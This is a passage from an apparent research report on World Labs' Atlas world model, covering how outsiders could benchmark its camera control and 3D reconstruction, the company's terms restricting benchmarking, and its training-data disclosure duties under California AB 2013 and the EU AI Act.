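| HY-World 2.0, April to May 2026 | Technical report | About 1.2, 17 and 80 billion for the main parts | — | — | For running the model, released in stages | Public, released in stages | Tencent |
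| LingBot-World 2.0, July 2026 | Technical report | 14 and 1.3 billion | Types only | — | For running the model, no deployment code | One version on the model page, non-commercial | Robbyant and *WorldRoamBench* |
| V-JEPA 2.1, March 2026 | Research paper | 1 and 2 billion, plus smaller versions | — | — | Public | Public, non-commercial | Meta |
| Atlas, September 2026 | None | Undisclosed | "Large diverse corpus" | Undisclosed | None | None | World Labs |
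| Atlas, December 2026 | Technical report | 14 billion | Images and video, then smaller depth datasets | — | Planned for early 2027 | Planned for early 2027, license not announced | World Labs |

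## How outsiders can test Atlas

Nobody outside World Labs appears to have published a measured result for Atlas. A limited set of web, news and preprint searches on December 6, 2026, more than three weeks after the public release, found demonstrations and praise but no scores. Outsiders could repeat most of the camera test and run something close to the reconstruction test for a few thousand dollars. The main obstacle may be World Labs' terms of service, which restrict benchmarking.

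### What users have published

The closest thing to an outside test is *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026), a hands-on article that the Chinese technology site ifanr published the day after the release. The reporter gave Chisel a notebook sketch of houses, a tree and a winding path. Chisel's built-in agent turned the sketch into a rough 3D model, placed cameras, and fixed errors such as floating objects. The article shows the workflow clearly, but not how accurately Atlas follows a camera path.

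The article also repeats praise from Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z, who considers Atlas the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. World Labs lists a Martin Casado among the interns on its December report, so he may not be an outsider.

Academic papers have had little time to include Atlas. *Autoregressive View Model* (Zhou, Rota Bulo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar model, AVM, six days after the Atlas release and does not include Atlas among its baselines. Researchers should be able to connect a hosted model to an academic test, since *WorldFoundry* (2026), a toolkit for running many world models, lists a verified connection to World Labs' Marble 1.1.

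### Measuring a camera path without raters

As in NVIDIA's test of Cosmos 3, a tester can use software such as Depth Anything 3 to estimate the camera's path from the generated video. The estimated path may have a different scale and starting point, so the tester aligns it with the requested one before measuring the difference. A simple method is to make both paths start at the same position, facing the same way, and then multiply the estimated positions by the scale that fits best:

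a = Σ (Cᵢ · Ĉᵢ) / Σ (Ĉᵢ · Ĉᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the requested position in frame i and Ĉᵢ is the estimated one. Suppose the camera in the kitchen scene should move 120 centimeters to the right without turning, and the tester checks three frames. Each pair of numbers in this table gives the distances to the right and forward.

| Frame | Requested (cm) | Estimated (arbitrary units) | Estimated, rescaled (cm) | Position error | Rotation error |
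|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 cm | 0° |
| 2 | (60, 0) | (7, 1) | (58.8, 8.4) | 8.5 cm | 2° |
| 3 | (120, 0) | (14, 2) | (117.6, 16.8) | 17.0 cm | 4° |

The scale is (60 × 7 + 120 × 14) / (7² + 1² + 14² + 2²) = 2,100 / 250 = 8.4 centimeters per unit. The average position error is 8.5 centimeters and the average rotation error is 2 degrees. The camera drifted forward and turned slightly, which a rater could easily miss.

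The rotation error comes from comparing two 3 × 3 matrices, R for the requested direction and R̂ for the estimated one:

θ = arccos((trace(RᵀR̂) − 1) / 2)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If the two directions match, it is 3 and the error is zero.

Rescaling also hides a movement that is too short or too long. To catch this, the tester could photograph the kitchen with an object of known size in it, such as a sheet of printer paper, and use that to set the scale.

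#### When the estimate fails

The software's main weakness is that it needs a consistent scene. If the kitchen table stretches or a cupboard vanishes between frames, no single camera path fits the video. The software may then fail to find a path, or report a camera jump that didn't happen. A large error can therefore mean that the model followed the path but drew the room badly.

Dropping the failed clips would hide a model's worst videos. Suppose the software can process only 60 of one model's 100 clips, with an average error of 2 degrees, and all 100 of another's, with an average error of 3 degrees. The first model would look better even though 40 of its videos were too inconsistent to measure. A safer measure is the share of all clips with an error below a fixed limit, counting failures as misses. *PixWorld* (2026) uses a related measure, which scores camera accuracy at limits of 30, 15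 and 5 degrees.

A second estimator helps separate the model's errors from the software's. *World in World* ran two estimators, Depth Anything 3 and ViPE, on every method's videos and compared each estimate with the requested path. Testers should also run the software on real videos with known camera paths. If it is typically off by 1 degree on those videos, a half-degree difference between two models means little.

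### WorldScore

*WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark that Fei-Fei Li helped create with other Stanford researchers, already measures camera control this way. The model being tested must continue from a starting image along a set camera path, following a text prompt that describes the next scene. *WorldScore* rates how well the model follows these instructions, the quality of the result and, for moving scenes, the motion. According to *WorldCache* (2026), *WorldScore* converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The static score averages the measures of control and quality, and the dynamic score adds three measures of motion.

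The camera score starts from a combined error:

e = √(rotation error × translation error)

If the path is a sideways movement with no turn, a model that never moves the camera has no rotation error. Because WorldScore multiplies the two errors, the combined error is then also zero, unless the benchmark catches this case separately. Anyone using WorldScore on Atlas should therefore publish both errors as well as the combined score.

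#### Current scores

Developers run WorldScore in different ways, so it is hard to name a leader. *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (September 2026) reported a camera score of 98.91 for its own method, 96.72 for Matrix-Game 3.0 and 90.50 for LingBot-World. Its method also had the highest average over ten measures, at 87.88, followed by LingBot-World at 74.79. But LingBot-World's camera score was only 3.91 in the November comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

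The length of the path probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a path of 721 frames, about three times the length of WorldScore's original one, on 26 scenes. They also tested short paths of 81 frames on 141 scenes from another dataset, DL3DV. This table shows their camera scores, with the errors for the long path:

| Model | Short path, score | Long path, score | Long path, rotation error | Long path, translation error |
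|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 68.92 | 83.74 | 1.55 | 0.087 |
| AVM | 96.48 | 70.67 | 1.71 | 0.172 |
| SEVA | 97.07 | 68.94 | 1.66 | 0.177 |
| LingBot-World | 58.45 | 3.91 | 36.23 | 0.464 |
| HY-WorldPlay 1.5 | 15.86 | 3.16 | 18.71 | 0.484 |
| DreamX-World | 61.73 | 2.09 | 23.97 | 0.478 |

Two of the first three models specialize in producing new views, and the third, AVM, works in much the same way. All three follow the long path far better than the other world models. AVM trained on other DL3DV scenes, so its score on the short paths may be slightly inflated.

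Adding Atlas to this table would show how quickly its small errors build up over a 721-frame path. The launch post doesn't include a WorldScore result, and the abstract and introduction of the December report don't mention the benchmark. WorldScore's fixed camera paths would have suited the September comparison well.

### Other benchmarks

*ORBIA* also suits Atlas well because it includes many models that accept camera positions. *WorldCrafter* (2026) lists 16 such baselines. WorldCrafter's fast model scored 80.50 overall and 85.79 for control, ahead of SolarWM-H3 with 76.32 and 79.93. LingBot-World 2 scored 65.98 overall.

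Most other benchmarks suit different kinds of world model. *iWorld-Bench* has 4,900 test samples in six types of task, mainly for models that respond to a user's actions. *WorldLens* scores driving models on 24 measures, and *WorldModelBench* uses 350 pairs of images and prompts to check, among other things, whether videos obey the laws of physics. A low physics score for Atlas would be useful to a robotics firm but would be little help in testing either of World Labs' September claims.

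World Labs reported no result from any of these benchmarks in September.

### Repeating the camera test

The September votes mixed the effects of model quality and instruction format, and a good retest would separate them. MiniMax H3, the rival that came closest to Atlas, now makes this easier. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an open-weight model, so outsiders can run a fixed copy. SolarWM-H3, judging by its name, is a version of H3 adapted to accept camera positions. If its weights are also public, a tester could give H3 a camera path in words and SolarWM-H3 the same path in numbers. The difference in their results would give a rough idea of how much the numbers help.

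SEVA and Cosmos 3 Nano would be sensible additions, because both accept camera positions. Before the full run, the tester should try one simple movement on every model, since a reversed axis in the path file would send a camera left instead of right.

#### Images and paths

A tester could take 300 new photographs, so that none were in the models' training data, and assign one path to each. A hundred paths would have one movement, a hundred would have two, and a hundred would have three. The photographs should include crowded streets and close-ups as well as empty rooms. The tester would give every model the same photographs and keep each model's first output, good or bad. For about 30 of the photographs, the tester could generate three videos per model to see how much the results vary by chance.

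A single photograph doesn't determine the scale of a scene, so the tester could measure the distance to one object in each photograph and use that distance to set the length of the movement.

#### Votes and measurements

Three people could vote on each pair of videos, which gives 900 votes for each rival. If votes on the same pair agree as strongly as in the earlier examples (ρ = 0.5), these are equivalent to 450 independent votes. At a preference rate of 75%, the margin of error would be 4 points overall and about 7 points for each path length. That would be enough to check World Labs' claim that Atlas's advantage grows with longer paths, if it grows by about ten points or more.

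To keep the raters blind, the tester should remove visible logos, match the videos' length and resolution, and show Atlas on the left in a random half of the pairs. Afterward, the tester could ask raters which videos they think came from the same model. If they guess well, the blinding did not fully work.

Raters should see a simple animated preview of the path, and the results for H3 should carry a note that the model received only words. The tester should then run the automatic camera measurement on all the videos, because a model might win the vote by making prettier videos, which would not lower its rotation error.

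### Repeating the reconstruction test

The reconstruction test is harder to repeat exactly, because World Labs scored one predicted point per pixel. ifanr lists videos and Gaussian splats as Viewfinder's outputs, but not depth maps. If the API doesn't provide them either, a tester would have to calculate distances from the splats.

This adds errors of its own. Splats are partly transparent, so the calculated distance is usually a weighted average of everything along the viewing ray. At the edge of a table 1 meter away, half of a pixel's weight might come from the table and half from a wall 3 meters away, giving a distance of 2 meters, where there is nothing. A tester could exclude such edge pixels for every model, but the score would still not be directly comparable with the 25.3 in World Labs' chart.

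HABI-12K's computer-generated rooms would provide exact distances. Laser scans of real scenes by the tester would also be useful, since neat synthetic rooms are easier than real ones. Viewfinder accepts up to 64 images, plenty for a test with few views. Pi3X should receive the same camera poses as Atlas. If Atlas's tools don't accept poses, Atlas, Pi3X and the retrained VGGT-Ω checkpoint should all work from images alone.

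The number of scenes matters because Atlas's average lead over Pi3X was only 3.4 points. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 60 scenes, the margin of error is 1.96 × 10 / √60, or 2.5 points, which is just small enough to detect a 3.4-point lead. With 20 scenes, it would be 4.4 points, which is too large.

### Cost and publication

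ifanr reported that Viewfinder charges 50 credits to render a frame and that a complete splat scene costs 5,000. At Marble's rate of 1,250 credits for a dollar, which may not apply to Atlas, the Atlas part of the retest and the votes on four rivals would cost about $2,400:

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas videos | 300 clips of 120 frames | 50 credits a frame | $1,440 |
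| Atlas splats | 60 scenes | 5,000 credits each | $240 |
| Votes | 900 for each of four rivals | 20 cents each | $720 |

Running the rivals and generating the repeat videos would cost extra. New users get 10,000 free credits, enough for 200 frames, so a free account could produce only one five-second clip. Testers could also spend more than their prepaid balance, because the balance check described in World Labs' *Credits* doesn't cap the cost of a request. World Labs bills the excess at the end of the month.

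The results would be most useful if the tester published the photographs, path files, prompts, individual votes, scoring code, the date of each run and every video, including failures. *WorldCompass* is a good example to follow because it publishes its 370 fixed test cases and the videos each evaluated model generated for them.

### What the terms of service allow

World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) may forbid this retest. Under the heading "Competitive Restrictions", users agree not to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". A rival company comparing Atlas with its own product would clearly risk breaching the terms. It is less clear whether a university would, because "competitive" could modify both "analysis" and "benchmarking" or only "analysis". If it modifies only "analysis", the terms prohibit all benchmarking.

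These terms date from January 21, 2026, almost ten months before Atlas became publicly available. They cover World Labs' products in general, so they probably apply to Atlas unless the company has replaced them or added separate terms. World Labs can change them at any time.

The terms contain no separate ban on publishing test results. Paying users own their outputs and may publish them, but only if their use complies with the rest of the terms, including the benchmarking clause. Free users may use outputs only for personal, non-commercial purposes, so a tester should use a paid plan. API users can't store responses for longer than the documentation allows, so keeping a public archive of the videos could break the terms.

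Under a stricter rule for products that are not yet generally available, users must keep information about them confidential, even their existence. This may be one reason no early-access partner published measurements between September and November, though the partners may have had separate agreements.

Another clause lets World Labs use uploaded images to train its models, so a private test set could end up in the training data for the next Atlas. Paying users can opt out, ideally before uploading anything, but free users cannot.

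A careful tester would ask World Labs for written permission first. The company could also add an exception for independent research, which would take little effort and make its own results more believable. Until it does, some universities may decide not to test Atlas because of the legal risk, even if World Labs would never enforce the clause against them.

### What still requires the weights or the training data

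Testers with access to the weights could extract depth maps directly and measure speed and memory use. They would also need the September checkpoint to reproduce the September scores.

New photographs and scans prevent contamination in a retest, but they can't show whether contamination affected the September results. One partial check is to run Atlas and Pi3X on rooms from an old public dataset and on similar new rooms. If, for example, Atlas's error rises from 12 on the old rooms to 20 on the new ones, while Pi3X's rises from 16 to 18, Atlas's training data may have included the old rooms. Atlas might also be worse at handling whatever makes the new rooms different. A searchable list of the training data would be much stronger evidence.

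## What the law requires developers to publish

The description of the training data is the only item missing from the September launch post that World Labs probably had a legal duty to publish. California requires such a description for generative AI systems that the public can use, and the European Union requires one for general-purpose models. The California duty most likely began in November 2026, when World Labs opened Atlas to everyone. The EU duty could have begun in September, but that depends on where the early partners were and how much computing power World Labs used for training, and it has disclosed neither.

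No authority appears to have ruled on Atlas under either law, so applying them to it takes some inference.

### California's training-data law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers developers of systems that "can generate derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio" (quoted in Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology*, 2024). Atlas clearly fits this description. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defense, none of which seems to apply to Atlas.

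A company also counts as a developer if it substantially modifies someone else's system, for example by fine-tuning it. If World Labs releases the Atlas weights as planned, a game studio that fine-tunes them on its own footage and offers the result to the public would also have to publish a summary.

The developer must post the documentation on its website. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a federal court described its core as a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. The law counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, so the summary should cover the depth datasets behind Atlas-3D if that version is part of the public product.

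For example, QuillBot, which makes writing software, published its disclosure, *AI Models and Training Data*, as a page of questions and answers about topics such as how much data the company uses and whether any of it is under copyright.

#### What World Labs has published

Two web searches found no AB 2013 summary for Marble or Atlas. World Labs may have posted one on the separate Atlas site or in its developer documentation, which the searches did not cover. The closest thing they found was a passage in World Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025), which says the company may train its models on public data, licensed datasets and synthetic data, as well as user uploads. The table compares the law's twelve topics with what World Labs has said in that policy, its terms of service and its posts on Atlas.

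| Topic in AB 2013 | What World Labs has said |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Broad categories only |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Images and video for pretraining, depth data for 3D prediction |
| Number of data points, which can be a range | Nothing |
| Types of data | Text, images, video and depth maps |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | "Commercially reasonable measures" to respect these rights |
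| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It may use licensed datasets |
| Personal information | It may use uploads, which can include people's likenesses |
| Aggregate consumer information | It may use aggregated user data |
| Cleaning and other processing | Anonymizing paying users' content where feasible |
| When the data was collected | Nothing |
| When the developer first used it | Nothing |
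| Synthetic data | It may use some |

The policy dates from November 12, 2025, a year before the Atlas release, and its use of "may" leaves open whether Atlas used any particular category. World Labs also promises yearly transparency reports in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), but those cover users who break its rules.

It is unclear how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, asked whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. World Labs' phrase in September, "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data", is even vaguer. It seems very unlikely to satisfy the law, because it does not address most of the law's twelve topics.

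The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that developers may struggle to document models that have evolved over time or that rely on scraped data of unclear origin. World Labs has an easier job than some developers because it trained Atlas from scratch and does not have to trace another company's starting weights.

### When the California duty began

The law applies when a system becomes "publicly available to Californians for use". The word "publicly" is easy to miss because the California Legislature's (2024) summary of an August 2024 version of the bill said only "made available to Californians". Foley & Lardner treat public availability as the key question, whether or not users pay.

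Early access for select partners probably doesn't meet this test. World Labs chose who got in, and its standard terms keep unreleased products confidential. Early access could arguably count because anyone could apply and the partners were outside companies, but it's hard to call a product publicly available when most applicants can't use it.

The November 12 release almost certainly meets it. World Labs is based in San Francisco, and its terms include a notice for California consumers. The duty may have begun a week earlier with the Frameboy demo, which generated new images for members of the public.

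According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers must post the documentation before making a system publicly available and again before any substantial modification, including a new version. The requirement could therefore apply again when the code and weights promised for early 2027 are released.

World Labs opened Marble to everyone on November 12, 2025, so Marble's summary was due first, by January 1, 2026, eight months before the Atlas launch. If World Labs has posted nothing for either model, it has probably been out of compliance since that January deadline.

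AB 2013 sets no penalty or enforcement procedure, according to the Mondaq article, so the consequences of violating it are uncertain. The attorney general could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### The challenge by xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable because they are not public (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that xAI's claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

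On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) pointed out that the decision is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI then asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

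The appeal was still pending in July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

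World Labs could make the same trade-secret argument as xAI, since a list of sources would help its rivals too. But xAI's pending lawsuit doesn't excuse World Labs from complying with AB 2013. The law has no trade-secret exemption, so the practical way to protect a secret is to keep the summary fairly general.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act divides disclosure among three audiences. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

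- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. This covers the architecture, parameter count, training process, training compute, energy use, and the data used for training and testing.
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This includes the parameter count.
- publish a summary of the training content, using the European Commission's template.

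The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

Under the Commission's template, developers must list the main public datasets, the broad types of licensed and synthetic data, and approximate amounts. For scraped data, a large company must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took. This information would help copyright owners more than it would help someone checking the reconstruction test. A depth dataset such as ScanNet is much smaller than a large video collection and might not be named, and developers do not have to list individual scenes.

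These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. They begin when a provider first supplies a model for use on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free, even if the public has no access. Commercial early access for a single European company could therefore have triggered them in September. World Labs could reply that its partners were only helping to test a prototype, because the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. That argument would be hard to make after the November API release, provided Europeans can use the API.

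In January, before Atlas, World Labs wrote in its terms that it classifies its services as "limited risk AI systems" under the Act. That classification doesn't determine what World Labs must publish about Atlas, because the risk classes concern systems and how people use them, while Article 53 concerns the underlying model.

#### Is Atlas a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, and a model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

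Atlas meets the second condition because it generates images from text. World Labs would also struggle to call Atlas narrow, because the company described its products as "general purpose world models" in the launch post and listed generation, reconstruction and simulation among the tasks Atlas performs.

The compute condition depends on the number of training tokens, D, which World Labs has not given. By the earlier 6 × N × D rule, a model with 14 billion parameters reaches the threshold at

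D = 10²³ / (6 × 14 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

The extra computation for teacher forcing would roughly halve this figure. The table also includes two higher thresholds. One is the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on evaluation and security. The other comes from a separate California law on the most powerful models.

| Threshold | Operations | Tokens needed | Tokens needed with teacher forcing |
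|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1.2 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 119 trillion | 60 trillion |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 1,190 trillion | 595 trillion |

Atlas very likely passes the first threshold, 10²³ operations. NVIDIA trained the generator of Cosmos 3 Super on about 15 times as many tokens as Atlas would need to reach it. At the speed NVIDIA reported for its chips, 128 of them would perform that many operations in about two weeks. That might cost $200,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, a small sum for a company that had raised more than $1.2 billion. Atlas is much less likely to pass the systemic-risk threshold, since even with teacher forcing it would need over three times as many tokens as NVIDIA used.

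#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, a month before the Atlas launch. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because 3% exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, the maximum fine for World Labs on its own was probably €15 million. The maximum could be far higher if the Commission counted AMD's turnover.

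The planned release of the weights could reduce World Labs' obligations. The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties toward regulators and other companies, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license that forbids commercial use, like LingBot-World 2.0's, would not qualify as open-source.

### What neither law requires

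Neither law would have required World Labs to publish most of what outsiders needed in September to check its two tests. The EU column in this table applies if the Act covers Atlas and the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Missing item | California AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary | Public summary, with more detail for regulators |
| Parameter count | — | For regulators and companies building on the model |
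| Training compute | — | For regulators |
| Known limitations | — | For companies building on the model |
| Scientific paper | — | — |
| Code and weights | — | — |
| Prompts, votes and evaluation code | — | — |
| Warning about a flawed baseline | — | — |
| Price and partners' names | — | — |

A film studio that only uses Atlas to make videos would probably get none of the private information, because the EU reserves it for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Neither law covers the August warning about VGGT-Ω, because it concerns another developer's model.

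Advertising law is more relevant to the benchmark claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. World Labs ran tests before saying that Atlas outperforms other models, so it has at least some basis. However, the camera test supports a narrower claim than the one the company made.

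The EU's directive on comparative advertising is stricter because it requires a comparison with a named competitor to be verifiable. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell its audience where and how to examine them. If a court treated the launch post as advertising in Europe, a rival such as MiniMax could argue that World Labs should have made the prompts and the number of votes available. World Labs might answer that the post was a research announcement, but the post ended by inviting readers to request access to the product.
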